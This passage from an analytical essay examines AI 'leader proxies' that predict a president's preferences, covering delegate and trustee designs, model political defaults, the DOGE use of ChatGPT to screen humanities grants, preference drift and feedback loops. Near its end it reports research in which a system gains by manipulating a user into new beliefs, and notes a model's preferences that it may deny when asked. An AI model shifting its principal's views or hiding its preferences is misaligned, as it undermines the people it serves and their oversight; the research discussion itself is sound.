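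Suppose a trustee proxy scored approval of the marsh permit at 70, 60, 50, 40, 40 and 40 over six successive periods, and refusal at 40, 50, 55, 60, 60 and 60. If α is 1, refusal has the higher total, 325 to 300. If α is 0.5, so that each period counts half as much as the one before, approval has the higher total, about 121 to 92. A president's speeches are unlikely to reveal his α, so whoever sets it would decide whether the permit is approved.

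The model's scores are doubtful too, because adding them up assumes that going from 40 to 50 is worth as much to the president as going from 60 to 70. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger points out that turning verbal ratings such as "liked" and "extremely liked" into numbers requires a similar assumption, that the steps between them are equal.

On contested policies, trustee votes that gave heavy weight to the long term moved towards each model's default, the answer it gave when asked for its own view with no voter in mind. The four models' votes matched their defaults 57 to 65 percent of the time as delegates and 72 to 83 percent as trustees. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. Most of the overall shift came from votes cast on behalf of Republican and lower-income voters.

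| Voter's party | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19% | 62% |
| Independent | 78% | 81% |
| Democrat | 92% | 86% |

*Agreement on contested policies, from Fulay and colleagues.*

On the five questions with expert agreement, trustee votes mostly moved towards the experts' position. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit of trustees and weigh it against the bias on contested policies. But every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five questions, so the votes could have moved because the trustees used better judgement or because they returned to the default. Telling these apart would require questions on which the experts agree and the model's default is wrong.

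Fulay and colleagues also acknowledge that the voters were invented, so nobody could compare the delegate votes with real ones or ask the voters whether the trustees had served them well. The smallest GPT model's support for tariffs and modified food changed with the policy's wording, which suggests that its scores did not reflect a stable judgement about the voter's interests.

The democratic argument for a proxy is stronger for a delegate than for a trustee. If officials should follow the president because voters elected him, they have a reason to follow a delegate that repeats his views. They have much less reason to follow a trustee that overrides those views based on its own estimate of his interests, since nobody elected the model. But the president hasn't expressed any views on the marsh for a delegate to repeat.

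### What fills a silent record

A language model can produce a fluent answer even when the corpus contains nothing relevant. The results for Republican voters suggest that a model acting as a delegate may then rely on what it has learned about the leader's party, while one acting as a trustee may rely on its own defaults. When deciding on the marsh permit for a Republican president, the delegate might favour the gas company and the trustee the wetland, though neither would be using information specific to him.

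Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured these defaults in detail. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world and made them choose the one they preferred, repeating questions with the options in reverse order. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

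P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. A good fit means that one ranking explains most of the choices.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also had more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because their training data overlaps. When the researchers repeated the test with 150 American policy proposals, most of the models clustered together politically, which they considered consistent with earlier reports that language models lean left.

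Mazeika and colleagues compared the models with more than 30 politicians and party averages, as simulated by Llama 3.3. Because the accuracy of such political simulations is in doubt, this comparison is weaker evidence than the clustering of the models themselves.

Because the defaults are so coherent, a proxy that relied on them for wetlands, food labels and broadband would give answers consistent with one another. An official might reasonably take this as a sign that the proxy had captured the president's outlook. Checking with another company's model would help less than she might expect if both models' defaults lean the same way.

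Asking the model about its leanings may not reveal them either. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the model may deny this preference if asked directly. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so a builder would have to measure the leanings of whichever model the proxy used.

A builder could run the same memo through the model several times, with different information each time, to find out how much of an answer comes from the president. In this invented example, each run scores support for the marsh permit from 0 to 100.

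| What the model receives | Support for the permit |
|---|---|
| The memo only | 35 |
| The memo and the president's party | 77 |
| The memo, his party, his name and the full corpus | 79 |

The president's name and everything he has said added only two points to what the model predicted from his party, but an official who saw only the last score might take it as strong evidence that he would approve. The prediction based on party may still be correct, but it will be least reliable for a president who won office by breaking with his party.

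Builders can also change a model's defaults. Mazeika and colleagues found that retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, including on questions outside the training set. Builders could not retrain a model to match a president's preferences in the same way if he had few recorded choices. Training it on his party's views instead would replace the model's leanings with the party's.

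### Patients who cannot answer

The most developed debate about predicting the wishes of someone who can't state them comes from medicine. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors often ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Relatives often guess wrong and find the responsibility distressing. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the Patient Preference Predictor, or P3, which would use large surveys to predict a patient's wishes from facts such as age and sex.

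Critics objected that even an accurate P3 would treat the patient as a typical member of a group. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, proposed the P4, a language model fine-tuned on information about the individual, such as their emails, interviews or health records. A leader proxy similarly tries to predict what the president thinks rather than what the party thinks.

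The full P4 doesn't exist yet. Starke, Jox and colleagues have built something like it with different machine-learning methods, and it predicted preferences with up to 70.6 percent accuracy. They reported that this was at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. Starke and Jox had earlier criticized the P4, as its proposers note in their reply to the debate, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

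Earp and colleagues, who proposed the P4, defend it mainly by comparing it with relatives' judgment. They answer critics who wanted certainty that a decision would match the patient's wishes by arguing that no relative can provide this, and perhaps not even the patient could. Researchers can still compare the methods by describing a medical situation to healthy people, asking what each would want, and checking how well relatives and software predict the answers. A government could do the same by asking the president about hypothetical permits and having officials and the proxy guess his replies. This would measure how well officials guess the president's wishes now, a figure missing from Rozenshtein's argument.

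Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient requires understanding the reasons behind his preferences, and that a language model can't understand them. Earp and colleagues doubt that such understanding is necessary, and note that a P4 could still cite reasons for relatives to assess. This is a good reply when the patient left a record of his reasons, such as a 1990 email saying he never wanted to live the way his friend's father did after a stroke.

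Starke and Jox also warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem, because builders can choose how strongly fine-tuning changes the model. Stronger fine-tuning may work when the patient's own data contain his view, but stronger fine-tuning on a president's speeches about gas won't teach a model what he thinks about marshes.

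Other critics worry that relatives may find a numerical answer hard to resist or feel that they have to justify disagreeing with it. Earp and colleagues would make the P4 optional and keep humans responsible for the decision. Officials would probably find a leader's proxy harder to resist because, unlike relatives, they could lose their jobs for ignoring it.

Schwan asked whether the P4 should predict what the patient would actually choose or what best fits his values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. If a man refused injections all his life because he was terrified of needles, they don't think doctors should withhold an intravenous drug from him now. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (2026), Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues move further towards the trustee's role by proposing to use preference prediction to judge a patient's best interests.

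With a president, the same reasoning would let aides overrule him in his own name. They could say he would have chosen the other site for the pipeline station if he weren't so worried about the midterms. Doctors can justify overriding a patient's phobia because the treatment is for the patient's benefit. Fear of losing an election may be a bad reason for a president's decision, but voters are supposed to be able to influence him through that fear.

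The comparison with medicine also fails because an official can usually ask the president. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* holds that AI must not replace a patient's current account of what he wants when he is able to take part. A president, unlike a comatose patient, is able to take part. He is too busy to answer a million questions, but he can answer an important one or say which official he trusts to answer it.

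A leader's silence may also be deliberate. A president who appoints a wetlands expert and then never mentions wetlands may want her to decide. If so, an AI proxy that invents a view for him and sends it to her goes against the only preference he has shown on the subject.

The moral argument for following a prediction is also weaker. A patient's wishes carry special weight because the decision concerns his own body and life, and he bears most of the harm if the P4 is wrong. If a proxy wrongly predicts that the president would approve the marsh permit, 60 farms flood. The farmers' interests would count even if the prediction were right. The president's authority over them comes from his office, and whether a prediction of his preference carries that authority is a legal question, however accurate the prediction is.

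### Using predictions in policymaking

Policymakers can use predictions without delegating decisions to them. Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, distinguish between using AI as a source of knowledge and using it as part of the procedure for making policy. They also separate predictions about groups from predictions about individuals, and predicted preferences from inferences about values. They focus mainly on what the public wants, and suggest that policymakers use models to look for likely objections, check their beliefs about what people will accept, and help justify proposals. They think the worries about predicting preferences are legitimate but manageable if policymakers use AI in these ways.

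An official handling the marsh permit could use a proxy in the same way. It might find the president's promise to farmers, which she had missed because she was thinking about gas, and predict that he would object to flooding 60 farms. She could check the speech, ask the company about other sites and mention the conflict in her memo. If the proxy were wrong about the president, she would have wasted an afternoon. If the procedure used the proxy's score to approve or block the permit automatically, the same error would decide the case.

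*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) likewise treats predicted preferences as a means of discovery and warns against making them binding, partly because the context of a decision shapes what people prefer. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* adds that people do not necessarily prefer what is valuable, so even a perfect forecast of what they want would not settle whether a policy is justified. Both papers discuss the public's preferences, but their points also apply to a president's.

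*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether an AI system should aim at anyone's preferences. It proposes that a system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. An assistant for permit officials would then start from the legal criteria for filling a wetland, which stay the same under a new president unless the law changes. It would consider the president's priorities only where those criteria leave the official a choice.

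## Using the proxy to check and route decisions

A government could use the same proxy, with the same error rate, to help staff rehearse a meeting, to comment on a memo, to choose who reads the memo next, or to approve or refuse requests without human review. Each use gives the model's output more authority than the one before.

### Four uses, from rehearsal to refusal

Some Uber staff already rehearse with a model of their chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. According to Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026), he said on a podcast that a team member had told him about a "Dara AI" that teams present to before presenting to him. NDTV's *Uber CEO Reveals Employees Are Using His AI Clone Before Approaching Him* adds that teams use it to anticipate his feedback. His secondhand account is thin evidence of how many teams use it or how well it predicts his reactions.

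In a rehearsal, the official sees the proxy's objections in private and can ignore them. The leader still hears the real presentation, so the team soon finds out whether the proxy was right. The team could test the model with little effort by writing down the predicted objections beforehand and comparing them with the leader's actual ones.

However, the leader hears only the proposals that his team keeps after rehearsing with the proxy. If the proxy wrongly predicts that he would hate an idea, the team may drop it and he will never hear about it. Khosrowshahi said that slide decks have been "beautifully honed" by the time they reach him, but this honing can also remove an awkward slide that he would have wanted to ask about.

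In an advisory alignment check like the Treasury employee's, the official can send her draft unchanged whatever the score. How free she feels to do so depends on who else sees the score. If only she sees it, she can ignore it without consequence. If the software attaches it to the memo, her supervisor may ask about a 20 out of 100, and she will have to defend her draft. An optional check can then become compulsory in practice without any change to the model, and officials may start writing to get high scores.

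With routing, the score determines who handles the memo next. The software might send memos that score above 75 straight to the official who signs them, memos below 25 to a political appointee, and the rest to a policy office with expertise in the subject. The author sees where her memo went, perhaps with a reason, but can't change the route unless the government gives her a way to appeal. Whoever receives the memo can still approve it, but a memo that waits three weeks on an appointee's desk may miss a budget deadline.

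Routing also determines what senior people don't see. A memo that scores 80 is sent for signature without an appointee reading it, so nobody at that level will notice if the score is wrong.

A memo may be escalated to a senior official because the proxy predicts that the leader would object, or because his record doesn't settle the matter. The official needs to know which, because she should check the prediction in the first case and has to help decide the policy in the second. If the software marks both kinds of memo "flagged", she may mistake a gap in the record for the leader's opposition.

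With automatic approval or refusal, nobody reads the request before the result takes effect. An official might later reverse some results after seeing a weekly list, or an applicant might appeal. A government could also automate only approvals or only refusals. If it approves unflagged requests automatically and sends flagged ones to a human, the human can catch wrongly flagged requests, but requests with conflicts that the proxy missed still go ahead. If it refuses flagged requests automatically, wrongly flagged ones are refused immediately.

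| Use | What the official sees | What she can override |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Predicted objections, in private | Everything |
| Advisory check | A score, its sources and perhaps new wording | The score, though she may have to explain why |
| Routing and escalation | Where her memo went, perhaps with a reason | Not the route, though the recipient can still approve the memo |
| Automatic approval or refusal | The result, after it takes effect | Nothing beforehand, and the result only by reversing it or on appeal |

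### A worked example with 10,000 memos

Suppose a proxy checks 10,000 memos in a year, and 500 of them conflict with what the president wants. It flags 90 percent of those, or 450, and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 9,500, or 950. Only 450 of its 1,400 flags, or 32 percent, are right.

Most of the flags are wrong because acceptable memos outnumber conflicting ones by 19 to 1. If the proxy wrongly flags even a modest share of the acceptable memos, it produces more wrong flags than correct ones, even when it catches most of the conflicting memos. The proxy classifies 90 percent of the memos correctly, which is less than the 95 percent it would get by never flagging any.

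The flags become less reliable where conflicts are rarer. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that the model would matter most in the remote corners of government. If only 1 percent of the memos there conflict with the president's wishes, the same proxy would catch 90 of the 100 conflicts in 10,000 memos and wrongly flag 990 other memos, so about 8 percent of its flags would be right. It would probably do worse in practice, because the president's record contains the least about the subjects handled there.

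The builder can change the balance between false flags and misses by moving the threshold, the score below which the proxy flags a memo. If the scores of conflicting memos and of acceptable memos each follow a bell curve of the same width, the figures above put their centres about 2.6 standard deviations apart. That is enough to calculate the rates of false flags and misses at other thresholds.

| What the proxy flags | Conflicts caught | Conflicts missed | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
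|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only clear conflicts | 350 | 150 | 190 | 540 | 65% |
| Probable conflicts (the original example) | 450 | 50 | 950 | 1,400 | 32% |
| Anything doubtful | 490 | 10 | 2,850 | 3,340 | 15% |

*Illustrative figures for 10,000 memos, 500 of which conflict with the leader's wishes.*

If the builder starts by flagging only clear conflicts and then adds probable ones, the proxy catches 100 more conflicts but also raises 760 more false flags, or about eight for each extra conflict caught. Flagging doubtful cases as well catches only 40 more conflicts and adds 1,900 false flags, or nearly 48 for each. That last step makes sense only for someone who considers a missed conflict at least 48 times as bad as a false flag.

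A White House aide might well see little harm in false flags, because she doesn't deal with the consequences. False flags burden the officials who have to defend or rewrite acceptable memos, the people who review the flags, and the public waiting for an answer. A miss mainly harms the president, whose policy an agency has contradicted, and anyone the policy would have helped. If the aide's boss blames her for every miss and she never hears about a delayed grant, she will prefer a threshold that flags almost everything.

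The harm from a false flag also depends on how the government uses it. If flags are only advisory, the writers of the 950 acceptable memos each lose perhaps an afternoon. If flagged memos go to reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each, the 1,400 flags take about 467 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks for one person. If the government automatically refuses flagged proposals, it rejects 950 acceptable ones. Human reviewers could also reject them if they accept the flags without much checking.

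Missed conflicts are harder to discover. Of the 8,600 memos the proxy leaves unflagged, 50 are conflicts, so a person would have to read 172 on average to find one. In a rehearsal, the leader hears the proposal himself and can object, but in the other three uses the conflict may go unnoticed until the policy has caused trouble.

### How DOGE screened humanities grants

The closest documented practice is the Trump administration's screening of humanities grants. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to fund research, archives, museums and teaching. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, a writers' guild and several grant holders sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) used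 emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how officials had chosen which grants to end.

By law, the NEH's chair awards its grants, but normally has to wait for the advice of a council that includes 26 private citizens. In practice, outside experts and staff assess each application before the council does. The agency rarely took a grant back. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall it happening only a couple of times, when recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

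Trump began the review with executive orders. On 20 January 2025 he told agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and for "environmental justice", as far as the law allowed. In a second order that day, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". On 26 February he gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with DOGE staff.

NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 on its connection to these subjects, as low, medium, high or not applicable. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had administered grants or worked in government before that year. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and listed some of the results as "Craziest Grants".

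Fox then gave ChatGPT the short spreadsheet description of each grant that NEH staff had rated not applicable, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and adding an explanation. He did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

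ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. Its explanation summarised the project and ended with "#DEI". It also answered yes for an edition of all the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" pavilion for a whale skeleton. Its explanation for counting the digitisation of old Boston Pops concert recordings was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, equity and inclusion.

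McMahon chose these examples because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often ChatGPT was wrong. She suspects it may have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but Fox's question explains a good deal by itself. He asked whether each project related "at all" to an undefined term, and nearly every humanities project has some connection to culture, history or identity. He had in effect told the model to flag anything doubtful, and the grant holders suffered the consequences when it flagged projects wrongly.

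Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings in a spreadsheet that listed a yes or no and a one-line "DEI Rationale" for each grant. Michael McDonald, then the agency's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales, and later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. On 31 March Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

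McDonald replied on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. He added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the NEH. The agency's chief information officer, who had helped compile the original ratings, told one grant holder that he and other NEH staff hadn't realised it was happening.

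DOGE marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. Of the grants that DOGE ended, 1,057 had a DEI label. The others were all awarded by the previous administration.

For grant holders, this procedure was very close to automatic refusal, although formally DOGE only recommended and the acting chairman, McDonald, decided. McDonald saw a one-line reason and objected, but was overruled. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

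### The ruling of May 2026

The government at first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, none of which described keyword searches or AI. McMahon ordered it to look again, and it produced about 3,700 more. On 7 May 2026 she ruled against the government without a trial.

She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment, because officials had singled out private scholarship for the views they thought it expressed and for its association with the Biden administration. She also held that they violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and similar traits as criteria. Fox testified that a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans was DEI because it focused on "a singular race". She further held that DOGE's staff had no legal power to choose which grants to end, because Congress had given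 authority over NEH funding to the agency's chair.

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She reasoned that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

A more accurate model would not have made the terminations lawful. McMahon wrote that it didn't matter whether the labels were coherent, because officials had ended grants based on the ideas they thought the grants expressed. Even if ChatGPT had identified every DEI project perfectly, the government would still have been punishing a viewpoint, and DOGE would still have lacked the power to terminate the grants.

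McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds, but did not require it to pay out the money immediately. Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported that it was not yet clear whether the government planned to appeal. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* listed the case as ongoing in June 2026. That could mean the government had appealed, or only that McMahon had kept the power to enforce her order.

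### A policy category is not a person

Fox asked ChatGPT whether a project belonged to a policy category, not what Trump would want, and he gave it none of the president's speeches, orders or posts. His screen was therefore not a leader proxy. The case is good evidence about how officials under time pressure may use a model's yes-or-no answers, but not about how well a model can predict a leader's decisions.

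The difference could have affected particular grants. ChatGPT labelled as DEI a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs. McMahon pointed out that the first Trump administration had condemned that persecution. A proxy with a good corpus might have found the administration's statements and spared the grant. It would have had much less evidence to use in the case of the Roman laws.

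Officials nevertheless described the results as the president's own preferences. McDonald's talking points stated that "the President does not like" the terminated grants. Trump had made his opposition to DEI clear, but he probably had no opinion about the whaling museum. Wolfson also testified that Fox and Cavanaugh came to include any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI. That broader test is closer to the alignment check Rozenshtein described, and DOGE's staff applied it using their own idea of the priorities.

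### How the White House reviews regulations

Human reviewers in the White House already check draft regulations against the president's priorities. They work in the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, and review drafts under Executive Order 12866, which Bill Clinton signed in 1993. Agencies send OIRA only significant drafts, such as those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The office has a few dozen staff and reviews several hundred drafts in a typical year.

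An agency submits its draft, with a cost-benefit analysis for a major rule. OIRA's analysts question the draft, ask other departments for comments and negotiate changes. The review can normally take up to 90 days, which officials can extend. OIRA can return a draft with a written explanation, and a dispute it can't settle with the agency can go to the president. When the agency publishes the rule, it has to identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion.

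A proxy could score 10,000 memos in a few hours. At 500 regulations a year, OIRA would need 20 years to review that many, although a regulation takes far longer to review than a memo. The slower process gives the agency a chance to argue back, and another department may point out something that neither the agency nor OIRA knew. McDonald could argue back too, but only with people who had already decided to move fast.

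OIRA also selects drafts by their importance, whereas a routing proxy would select them by predicted disagreement. If a rule would cost billions and the proxy predicted that the president would like it, OIRA would still review it, but a routing system might let it through without any senior official reading it. The proxy would be more useful for the many smaller documents that OIRA never sees. A government could use it to flag those that seem to conflict with the president's preferences and send them to human reviewers. In the example above, the reviewers would receive 1,400 memos a year, more documents than OIRA usually handles, and about two-thirds would be false alarms.

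### Whether an alignment check would appear in the federal AI inventory

Most federal agencies have to publish an annual inventory of their uses of AI, a requirement that dates from a 2020 executive order. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses. A civilian agency that built a tool to compare its memos with the president's priorities would normally have to include it, so the inventory is a sensible place to look for the first such tools.

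An agency could still run a proxy without anyone recognising it in the inventory. The inventory leaves out national security systems, and a brief entry for a tool that reviews documents may not reveal what the tool compares them with. Staff can also screen documents without setting up anything their agency would consider a system, as Fox did with only a spreadsheet, a chatbot and one question. The government produced the records of his method only after the grant holders had sued and McMahon had rejected its first set of documents.

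## Preference drift and the limits of spot checks

An agency that ran alignment checks throughout a four-year term would have to keep the proxy up to date. Preference drift is a growing gap between what the proxy predicts and what the leader now wants. In the one sentence of his lecture that addresses it, Rozenshtein suggests keeping the model accurate by "periodically sampling a few decisions and validating them with the president". Whether that would work depends on what causes the drift, how many decisions the president checks, and whether his views have stayed independent of the proxy.

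### Four causes of drift

The most obvious cause of drift is that the leader changes his mind. On 6 August 2020 Trump signed an executive order barring Americans, after 45 days, from doing business with the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, which he called a threat to national security. In March 2024 he posted that getting rid of TikTok would double Facebook's business. On 20 January 2025 he signed another order, instructing the attorney general to wait 75 days before enforcing a law that banned the app unless its owner sold it. In it he said he wanted to save the platform while protecting national security. A proxy built in 2023 would probably have objected to a memo proposing that an agency open a TikTok account, but by August 2025 the White House had opened one itself.

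The leader's aims may also stay the same while events change which decisions serve them. Suppose a president wants cheap gas and approves export terminals while the country has plenty. After a hard winter empties the storage tanks, the same aim is a reason to oppose exports. If he hasn't said so, no text in the corpus contradicts his earlier approvals.

Language models often miss changes of this kind. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI assistant that she cycles to work every day, and months later mentions that she has broken her leg. The researchers built 400 such cases and asked three questions about each. In the cycling example, one question asked whether she still cycled, another requested a bicycle maintenance plan on the assumption that she did, and the third asked for a commuting plan. The best system they evaluated got 55.2 percent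 right overall, and models often accepted an outdated assumption when the question contained one. An official who begins her query with "since the president supports gas exports" would supply such an assumption if the president's position had changed. Stronger models released since the paper came out in May 2026 may do better.

A third cause is a corpus that lags behind the leader or contains enough old text to outweigh the new. In the broadband example, a document's weight halved every 12 months. A four-year-old speech would count for a sixteenth as much as a new one, so 20 speeches of that age repeating a position would still outweigh one new statement abandoning it.

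Even a proxy that finds the new statement may not use it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave two open models sets of four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. When the newest statement about a fact appeared with three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Swapping one unrelated statement for an outdated version of the same fact lowered accuracy to 44.6 percent for the smaller model and 87.8 percent for the larger, and every error was the outdated answer.

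The outdated statements were often true in the real world, such as that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the newer ones were invented. The models may have favored the outdated statements because of what they had learned in training, rather than because the statements were older. That makes the result harder to interpret, but a president's famous former positions would have the same advantage, because they usually appear many times in a model's training data.

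Finally, the government may replace the proxy's underlying language model, perhaps because its maker has withdrawn the old version. *TwinVoice* (2025), which tested how well models simulate particular people, found that newer models were more accurate than their predecessors but still failed to keep a person's opinions stable. An upgrade could therefore improve the proxy overall but make some correct answers wrong. If it changed 4 percent of answers, 40,000 decisions in a million would change even though the president's preferences had not.

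Staff can look for this last kind of drift without involving the president by running old memos through both versions and reading the ones where the outputs differ. They can also check on their own whether the corpus is missing recent statements. A change of mind that he hasn't announced is much harder to detect, because only he can report it.

### How the proxy learns from its own drafts

A government that used the proxy to draft documents as well as check them would create a further problem. In the broadband example, a memo proposing to let satellite companies compete for grants scored 60 out of 100, below the 75 required for the proxy to recommend approval. Suppose an aide then asks the proxy to draft a presidential memorandum on rural services. The passage with the most weight in the corpus is the order to fund the cheapest technology that is fast enough, so the draft includes a sentence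 welcoming satellite companies.

The president signs it along with 39 other documents and never discusses that sentence. Staff then add the memorandum to the corpus as a signed directive with this week's date. When the next official submits a memo on satellite grants, the software finds the new sentence. If the sentence has a similarity of 0.90 and gets the same type weight as an order (0.8), it adds 0.72 in support. The memo's score rises from 60 (0.30 out of 0.50) to 84 (1.02 out of 1.22), and the proxy recommends approval. A second memorandum drafted the same way would raise the score to 90.

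His signature is weak evidence, because he might equally have signed a draft that favoured fibre. The next version of the proxy gives the earlier version's guess about his view more weight than anything he had said himself.

Text that the president wrote himself can also pick up a model's views if an aide asks the model to tidy it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models significantly altered the meaning of people's essays even when told to correct only the grammar. Once such text is in the corpus, the search software may rank it above human-written passages with similar meanings, a tendency described in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026). This bias depends on how developers trained the system. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026),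 one retriever ranked human text much higher after training on human-written passages, and model text much higher after training on model-written versions of them. A builder can therefore test for the bias and choose a different retriever.

If engineers also fine-tune each new version on the corpus, the proxy's guesses enter its weights. Researchers use the term model collapse for the loss of quality that results when models train repeatedly on model output. In the simplest mathematical case, a program estimates a bell curve from data, draws new data from its estimate, and repeats the process. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that the curve's spread shrinks to zero, so every draw ends up the same. A proxy whose answers narrowed in the same way would lose the president's rarer positions, including the ones that distinguish him from his party.

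Keeping real data in the training set helps, but researchers disagree about how much. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also cites other work arguing that adding model output to a growing pile of real data only delays collapse. A president's corpus grows in this way, because his old speeches stay in it. But a builder who gives recent text more weight to catch changes of mind also gives more weight to the documents that the proxy is most likely to have drafted.

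Avoiding collapse might not keep the proxy's politics stable either. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports research in which political bias grew over repeated training cycles even after researchers had controlled collapse.

### How the leader comes to agree with the proxy

Meanwhile, the president may be learning from the proxy. Researchers call a prediction performative when making it changes the thing it predicts. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was bound to fail for this reason, because any authoritative forecast would change what people did. A traffic forecast can prove wrong because drivers avoid the road predicted to be busy. But a president who is shown a forecast of their own decision is more likely to be swayed towards it than away from it.

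Later economists proved that a prediction can influence an outcome and still be correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that software can always find such predictions efficiently, but that they are not always desirable. Suppose a president approves 80 percent of memos when a proxy predicts an 80 percent chance of approval, but only 20 percent of the same memos when it predicts a 20 percent chance. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, but neither shows what he would have decided on his own.

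The effect may last beyond a single decision. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote a post about whether social media was good for society, some with suggestions from a model that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose model favoured social media said it was good for society, while the views of people who wrote without an opinionated model were balanced. The experiment covered one short task on a subject that most participants probably didn't feel strongly about. A president has firmer views on his main issues, but perhaps not on minor ones such as organic labels.

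Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, combined both feedback loops in one model. In each round, a generator produces candidates, a user picks the ones she likes, and the generator trains on her picks. Her preferences then move slightly towards what the generator now produces:

new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average output

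Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the leader adapts. Suppose a president's view is at 0 on a scale, the proxy's version of it is fixed at 10, and β is 0.05 a month. The president's view moves to about 4.6 in a year and 9.1 in four years. An aide who compared the two each year would see the gap close and conclude that the proxy was becoming more accurate, even though the proxy had not changed. This value of β is invented, and nobody has measured one for a head of government.

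Wei and colleagues tested their version with an image generator and a simulated user who initially preferred aeroplanes. Aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent of the images to over 95 percent after 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. But when real photographs made up 90 percent of each round's training data, the ten kinds of image kept nearly equal shares, whichever preference the user started with.

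They also prove that enough real data leads to the same final state from any starting point. At the experiment's settings, though, their formula guarantees this only if model output makes up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. The experiment itself is more encouraging, but it used pictures and an artificial user, so 90 percent isn't a safe figure for a president's corpus.

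A system may also have an incentive to change the person it serves. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would love them if he saw enough to become a believer. Showing him one scores −100 by his current preferences and +100 by the preferences he would then have. If engineers train a system to maximise his satisfaction at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so its best plan over any period longer than two steps is to convert him.

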